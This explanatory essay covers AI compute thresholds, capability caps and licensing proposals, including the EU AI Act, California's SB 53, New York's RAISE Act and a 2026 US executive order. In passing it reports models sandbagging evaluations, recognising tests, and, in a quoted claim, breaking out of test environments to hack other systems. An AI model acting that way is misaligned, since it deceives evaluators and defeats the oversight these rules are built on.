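# Compute Thresholds, Capability Caps and the MAGIC Proposal for an International AI Agency

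## What compute thresholds and capability caps are

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a developer training an artificial intelligence model becomes subject to a legal rule. The rule can range from a duty to notify the government to an outright ban. If the rule is a ban, the threshold is called a compute cap. Capability thresholds and capability caps work the same way, but they depend on what the model can do, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

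People who argue for caps fear several dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists economic upheaval, war, engineered pandemics and automated police states. It ranks the permanent loss of human control to superintelligence above all of these, where superintelligence means AI that substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Proposed remedies range from extra scrutiny of the largest models, through licences and limits on capability, to a worldwide halt. One 2023 proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would reserve all work above a global cap for a single international laboratory. Critics reject caps and licences altogether.

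### How a training run adds up

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Before training, the parameters are more or less random. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the model's training compute. Running the finished model takes further computation, called inference compute, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

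FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second, while FLOP counts the total operations performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. The difference matters legally because governments have set thresholds in both units. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, had one reporting threshold for the total compute of a training run and another for the speed of a computing cluster. An owner could cross the cluster threshold even if no one ever trained a model on the hardware.

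For a language model there is a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 has a straightforward origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Tracing the error back through the model and computing the adjustments costs roughly four more. So a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

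6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a public database of models, lists exactly that figure for one of Meta's Llama 3 models. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, N in the formula counts only the active parameters, so a model with a very large advertised size can have quite modest training compute.

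No single chip could do this work in a useful time. An H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40% of top speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 500 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model, and 10,000 of them would need 18 days.

Training requires specialized chips because it consists mostly of huge numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel, which ordinary processors do poorly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the H100's release price at $34,000 and the needs of a frontier project, one at or near the highest capability of its time, at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts. As of March 2025, the fastest AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon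 Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), its hardware cost about $7 billion and it required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Much of the case for regulating compute rests on this scale, because a training run that needs a power station's worth of electricity is hard to hide, or at least harder to hide than a run on a few machines.

The time a training run takes to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the product of the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days, and 10²⁶ in about 290 days. The second figure is close to the practical limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer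 who started later would end up ahead. Going well past 10²⁶ FLOP therefore requires more or faster chips. OpenAI used both for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were of a newer generation than the H100.

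A FLOP has no fixed precision. Chips can compute with 16-bit numbers or coarser 8-bit ones, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles the speed. Most rules count both kinds of operation equally, so a developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can reach the same threshold in half the time on the same machines.

### Known models on the scale

Five powers of ten come up repeatedly in laws and proposals. The table lists them alongside actual models. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are the ones Scher and colleagues use. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Our World in Data's December 2026 summary of Epoch AI's database. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, and the rest come from its list of large models.

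| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | Models of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 42 minutes | By the 6ND estimate, 1 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | DeepSeek-V2 (1.0 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10²⁵), GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶, a speculative estimate), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶), Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
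| 10²⁷ | 8 years | GPT-6 Astra (9.4 × 10²⁶) |

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, falls far outside the range of this table. Training it took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026), so GPT-6 Astra took some fifty million times as much. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which means it increases tenfold about every nineteen months. A fixed threshold that only the very largest runs cross today will therefore soon cover many more. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a few months later Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

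These are mostly outsiders' estimates, and some are rough. Where a developer publishes the parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and the length of the run, outsiders can use the calculation above. Where it publishes nothing, Epoch AI often works backwards from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for plotting a trend, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The method put the Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 6.3 × 10²⁴, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Both models were below 10²⁵ but were estimated to be above it. Developers know their own figures, so a regulator that can demand them has a much easier job than an outside researcher.

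Less is known about models at the top of the scale. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading ones. GPT-6 Astra has the highest public estimate, but some company could well have passed 10²⁷ already without anyone outside it knowing.

### The measure and the consequence

To write any such rule, a government has to decide what to measure and what happens to a developer that crosses the threshold. People debating thresholds often conflate these two choices.

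Total training compute is the most common measure, largely because it is convenient. A developer can calculate it before the run begins, from the planned parameters and tokens, and a cloud provider can check it without reading the code. Heim and Koessler accept that tested capability is a better guide to risk, but it is much harder to measure, and nobody can test a model before it exists. They would use compute as a first filter, then capability tests to decide which precautions a model needs. Other options are cluster speed and the size of the business or its audience. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) mention the number of users as an alternative to FLOP in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor. They advise settling a rule's purpose before picking its threshold, and being ready to change both the metric and the number later.

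Even "total training compute" can be counted in different ways. Developers first train a model on general text (pre-training), then refine it with shorter rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 the later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, though they also cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A recital in the EU's AI Act instead counts the compute for everything the developer does to improve the model before release, including generating artificial training data. The choice matters more now that developers use substantial compute for reinforcement learning to make models reason.

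The mildest consequence of crossing a threshold is a duty to report. Under the US order, a company training a model above 10²⁶ had to notify the government and share its safety test results, but could carry on in the meantime. The next level is a safety duty. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Licensing is stricter, since it forbids the activity until a regulator approves it. A cap bans the activity with no option of approval. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues uses both approaches. Training runs above 10²² (the "Monitored Threshold") need approval and monitoring, and nobody may train above 10²⁴ (the "Strict Threshold").

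The effect of a threshold depends on what it triggers as well as on its number, and some of the lowest thresholds in this group carry the harshest consequence. A run at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of gpt-oss-120B's, would have required no notice under the US order's training threshold but would be illegal under the treaty.

An invented model, Heron, shows how far the results can diverge. A firm with $60 million in yearly sales trains Heron, which has 70 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 24 days. Pre-training takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁵. In tests, Heron gives novices more help with dangerous pathogens than the regulator allows. The lines for cluster speed, biology and sales below are illustrative.

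| Measure | Line and consequence | Heron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP, safety duties | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | No duties |
| All training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP, safety duties | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Duties apply |
| All training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP, report | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | No report |
| All training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP, ban | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Illegal to train |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, report | 10¹⁹ | No report |
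| Tested capability | Limit on help with pathogens, ban on release | Over the limit | Legal to train, illegal to release |
| Developer's yearly sales | $500 million, safety duties | $60 million | No duties |

The first two rows differ only in what counts as training. If the firm had stopped at 19 trillion tokens instead of 20, the total would have been 9.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the result in the second row would also have changed, even though users could hardly have told the resulting model from Heron.

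## Thresholds as a trigger for extra scrutiny

The most modest position on compute thresholds is that they should only select which models to examine, and that the examination should determine whether a model is dangerous. Its supporters argue that a regulator with limited staff needs an easy way to set aside the many models that almost certainly can't cause large-scale harm, and that training compute is the best one available for now. They don't claim that a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP separates dangerous models from safe ones. Heim and Koessler make this case in the most detail, and the laws in force in the EU and California largely fit it.

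### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that measures that track risk closely take more effort and are open to dispute, while easy measures are crude. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government or testing the model, and that more burdensome duties should wait for better evidence. They would let a compute threshold trigger some precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Regulators already use simple thresholds this way in other fields. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, even though crossing that threshold does not itself make a platform harmful.

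One advantage of compute is that a developer that knows its total before the run can have its security in place from the first day. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect, but if it cuts the compute and keeps its methods the same, it gets a weaker model. A high compute threshold also leaves out most universities and start-ups, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chip time in 2024 at about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

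That last advantage shrinks over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would cost a little over $3 million now. A fixed threshold will therefore cover smaller and smaller firms, even if the models they train are no riskier.

Heim and Koessler also concede a more basic weakness, which is that compute predicts risk only indirectly. Compute predicts a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss predicts what the model can do, and what it can do predicts the risk. Each of these predictions is imprecise. For example, some abilities appear suddenly as loss falls, and a few get worse before they get better. Risk also depends on things outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. For these reasons, Heim and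 Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy". The AI researcher Sara Hooker thinks it is too crude to regulate by.

It isn't clear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there are also reasons to raise it: the same improvements, along with cheaper chips, let more small developers reach any given threshold, and experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless. Heim and Koessler don't offer a formula, but they want regulators to review the threshold every few months, which no law discussed here requires.

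### What else a regulator could measure

A regulator could try to estimate risk directly, as the expected harm from releasing a model. Expected harm is what everyone cares about, but it is hard to estimate because general-purpose AI has little history to draw on and can go wrong in an enormous number of ways. Heim and Koessler think such estimates should inform decisions about precautions but not yet determine them.

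Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are more practical. The two main forms are standard benchmarks, which allow comparisons between models, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Neither can easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result a lot, and developers can choose tests that suit them. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This worry has become more concrete since 2024, as leading models now often recognise that they are being tested. Heim and Koessler therefore keep evaluations for the second stage, after the compute filter.

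The remaining candidate, effective compute, adjusts for better methods. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and it performs as well as a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods, the new model's effective compute relative to last year is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold in these units would not become outdated as methods improve, but it is hard to decide what "performs as well" should mean. Effective compute is easy to measure if it means equal loss, but is then no better a measure of risk than ordinary compute. Defining it by equal scores on tests of ability has all the problems of those tests. An outsider would also need to know the developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use and advise regulators against it.

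### The repealed American order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used its compute threshold almost purely to identify models for scrutiny. A company that was training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, share the results of any red-teaming, and describe how it was protecting the model's parameters. The order did not require red-teaming, though a company that had done none would have looked careless. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this lower threshold because there is much less evidence that compute predicts ability in biology, and many more groups can afford training runs of that size.

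The general threshold was deliberately set above every model that existed at the time. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model over it. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶, came out four weeks later. xAI may have had to notify the government before the rescission, since the duty covered runs still in progress, but no publicly known model above the threshold was released while the order was in force. The order therefore provides very little evidence about how well such a filter works.

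### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, and attaches heavier duties to it. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but developers can contest this. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to models with such capabilities.

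The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, applies the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The developer estimates its total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and the method behind it. Otherwise, it must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model.

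With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and the Commission advises it to add details of the model's design and training data. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe, because it views safeguards as a way to manage the systemic risk that a capable model still poses. All the duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

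The developer of Heron, the invented model with 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to notify the European Commission, even though the figure rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁵. It could argue that GPT-6 Astra used about ninety times as much compute and, presumably, that Heron's scores are far behind, and this argument might well succeed. But under the Commission's *Article 52*, the official text on procedure, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include tested capabilities, the size and quality of the training data, and reach, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one marker. The Commission could therefore still designate Heron because of its help with dangerous pathogens. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but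 only with new evidence.

So training compute triggers the inquiry, and evidence about a model's capabilities can end it, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. But the threshold is now too low. In 2024 they distinguished between thresholds set above, level with, and below the largest existing models. They placed the EU's in the second group and read the Act's phrase "most advanced" as a moving target that the threshold should follow. Under the Commission's guidelines, too, high-impact capability is not a fixed level. Yet the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ while the largest known training run has grown to 9.4 × 10²⁶, so it now catches many models well behind the leaders. Their providers have a stronger case for exemption than they would have had in 2024, but they have to make it separately for each model.

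The Commission could fix this without a new law. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it can amend the threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to one by April 2026. The EU amended other parts of the Act that year, but the official text as of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

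The threshold began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

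### How many models the thresholds catch

How much a stale threshold matters depends on how many models cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to forecast this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the world's total AI computation would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in data for 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median total number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

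| End of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When they used the same method to "predict" 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within their ranges. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar median for 10²⁶, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030 the three scenarios run from 61 to 528, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing around the median.

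The early evidence fits the forecasts. Kumar and Manning estimated that 23 models would be above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by the middle of 2025 if growth was steady. Epoch AI had identified 33 by then, plus 22 more that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Comparison is much harder in 2026 because many of the newest leading models have no public compute figure. The forecast was for two models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. The highest public estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is just below 10²⁷, which is within the forecast range but on the low side. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the coming months, which also suggests that growth has not stalled.

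These forecasts include some models that a regulator would not have to deal with and miss others that it would. The EU has no authority over a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, however much compute they used. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models, so they miss obscure ones, and neither counts the modified versions that other companies build. My rough reading of the numbers could be off by a factor of two, and I would still conclude that a threshold that covered a handful of companies' flagship models in 2023 will cover well over a hundred models within a couple of years.

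Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the frontier, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend through 2028. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest model, the threshold today would be 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would find this much easier to staff. But it makes sense only if the danger lies in being near the frontier, where abilities are new and poorly understood. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after a competitor trains one with twenty times the compute. The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest training run used, which companies increasingly do not disclose.

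### Combining compute with other measures

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues respond to these problems by matching thresholds to their purposes. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), on cost (including compute), on the model's tested abilities, and on its impact (such as its number of users). No single number can serve every aim. A government that wants to spare start-ups should look at the size of the business, one that wants to prevent misuse should look at the model's dangerous abilities, and one that fears widespread disruption should look at how widely the model is used.

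Practical limits narrow the choice of measure. Test results are available only after training and user numbers only after release, so a rule about how to select training data can't depend on either. Whether outsiders can check the measure also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many apparently decided it didn't.

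They conclude that compute should never be the only test, and that if governments use it at all, it works best as a first screen. They prefer tests of dangerous abilities and measures of real-world impact, but admit that neither is ready, because experts don't agree on which tests to trust and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who uses it. Their reasons for doubting compute go somewhat beyond Heim and Koessler's. Developers are moving computation from training to use, by letting models reason for longer before answering. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, called distillation, which gives the small models abilities that their own training compute doesn't reflect.

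They are also sceptical of general measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model, and a threshold based on headcount or sales could cover a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Some scholars nevertheless want to regulate developers instead of models.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those whose gross revenue, together with their affiliates', was over $500 million in the previous calendar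 year are "large" frontier developers. They must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A state agency is to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

New York's rule is almost the same as California's, though it began as a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and remove the prohibition. Under the agreed terms, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, starting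 on 1 January 2027. Some federal bills would make developers wait for permission, but neither state does.

Applying the compute test first excludes the retailer, which will never train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The revenue test is harder to defend as a safety measure. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet on sale could train one of the largest models in the world without having to publish a plan, although in California it would still have to report incidents. Neither test would have covered DeepSeek-R1, the example that worried Bommasani and colleagues, because it used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the compute threshold in either law.

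## Licensing: permission before training or release

Under the EU's and California's rules, a developer may train and release a model without asking permission. Supporters of licensing want developers of models above some compute or capability threshold to give a regulator evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and to wait for approval before going ahead. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

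### Who has to prove what

The case for licensing begins with the fact that evidence about a new frontier model's safety is usually inconclusive. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't easily rule one out. If neither the developer nor the regulator can prove its case, whether the model is released depends on which of them bears the burden of proof.

The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. If a regulator holds back a model that was safe, people lose its benefits for some months. If a dangerous model goes out, the harm may be permanent, and a developer that has published a model's parameters can never get them back. Let p be the probability that releasing a model now leads to a catastrophe, H the harm of that catastrophe, and B the benefit of releasing now instead of waiting for better evidence. Releasing now is worthwhile only if

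(1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying a model's release, the release is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is below about one in 1,000. Testing alone can't show that the risk is that low. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They therefore need 3,000 clean trials to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and a popular model may get millions of uses a day. A regulator would have as much trouble showing that the risk was above one in 1,000, so the model is released if the regulator bears the burden of proof and delayed if the developer does.

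Supporters add that the developer should carry the burden because it has the model, the training records and the specialists, and it profits from the release. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah who is sponsoring one of the bills discussed below, argues that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

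The argument is only as sound as its value for H. Anyone can justify banning almost any new technology by imagining a bad enough disaster, so supporters need independent reasons to think that models above the line could do that much damage, and a line that identifies those models. B may be larger than it looks if a delayed model would have sped up medical research, or if rivals elsewhere don't wait.

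### Reactors and medicines

Supporters often point out that nuclear power and medicine already work this way. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. It has to submit a safety analysis, and regulators have long used a benchmark of no more than about one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate this rate because they know how often pumps and valves fail and can work out which combinations would damage the core. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its parameters aren't parts with known failure rates.

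Drug law is a clearer example of what shifting the burden changes. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress reversed this default, so that a drug now needs FDA approval before it goes on sale. It also required manufacturers to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe. If the FDA is too overworked or undecided to act, the drug now stays off the market, whereas before 1962 it would have gone on sale. AI bills differ in the same way, with some giving the government power to block and others requiring its approval.

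Drug companies can test on a few hundred volunteers, stop if something goes wrong, and expect the results to hold for similar patients. Many leading AI models, unlike drugs, can detect when they are being tested, and a serious failure might harm people who never agreed to take part.

### When nobody can show that a model is safe

Nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a frontier model is safe. With a weak model, experts can try hard to get dangerous help from it, and if they fail, the developer can reasonably conclude that the model isn't capable of giving any. Once a model is capable of giving such help, the developer must instead show that its safeguards would hold against determined misuse, or that the model would behave well even where nobody could check. Researchers have partial methods for testing safeguards but no dependable way to show that a model would behave well unchecked.

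Supporters of licensing reply that this is the reason to require a licence. If an engineer can't show that a reactor design is safe, the regulator should withhold approval until the engineer has done more work. Requiring evidence of safety before granting permission would also give companies with billions of dollars at stake a strong motive to pay for the missing research. The evidence would only have to show that the risk is low enough, not that the model is harmless.

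This answer is consistent, but it makes licensing a more drastic policy than it sounds. Until the methods exist, a regulator with a strict standard would have to refuse the most capable models, making the licence a cap, while one with a loose standard would approve nearly everything. Legislators usually leave the standard to the agency, so a vote for licensing usually doesn't decide how restrictive it will be.

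### Before training, before internal use, before release

A licensing law also has to specify when a developer must seek approval. Requiring approval before training gives the most protection, because a model that doesn't exist can't escape or be stolen, but the regulator knows least at that stage. For Heron, the invented model that can help novices with pathogens, the regulator would see a plan for 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, a description of the firm's security, and no test results. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval before training for runs above 10²² FLOP, and MAGIC has a lower threshold that works similarly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would require laboratories to get permits from a new federal department (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission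 to Train AI Models*).

Approval before internal use comes after the model is finished, when the regulator can test it, but before the company's own staff start using it. This stage matters more than it once seemed to, because developers increasingly have their models write code and do research, with access to the company's own systems, well before customers see them. Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

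Approval before public release allows the most thorough testing and is the easiest to enforce, since a company can hardly hide a product it is selling. It does not prevent the model from being stolen or causing an accident inside the company. In Heron's case, the regulator would find the problem with pathogens and refuse approval, but the firm would still have the model.

### How the United States came to have licences in practice

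President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government vet leading AI models for national-security risks before release. PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that he had put off signing less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order therefore relies on a capability threshold, but only for cyber abilities. Under a "voluntary framework", the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose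 together.

Some officials had publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* adds that a May draft had allowed 90 days for the review.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which ordinarily restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company that sells access online can't easily tell which of its users are foreign. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations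 the government had vetted. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes the company's objection that this process shouldn't "become the long-term default". The same day, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. The two withdrawn models returned on 1 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), but did not publish it. Conner therefore could not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies may still share their models with other governments.

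This arrangement makes companies wait for permission, which is the main drawback of licensing, but brings few of its benefits. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't work towards it, and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was about safety. One commentator, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calls it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspects that the administration acted more because of its long feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than because it feared the model. The suspicion may be wrong, but the government has no good way to rebut it while the standard is secret. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful about the order itself, on the grounds that a proper mandatory system would first need a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

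### Four bills in Congress

S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, is the earliest of the four main federal bills. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or who takes steps to start such a training run. These developers must join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over the system's code, training data and parameters on request. Those who don't may not deploy the system, and the penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation. A year of violation at the minimum rate would cost $365 million, about a twentieth of the cost of the Colossus supercomputer's hardware.

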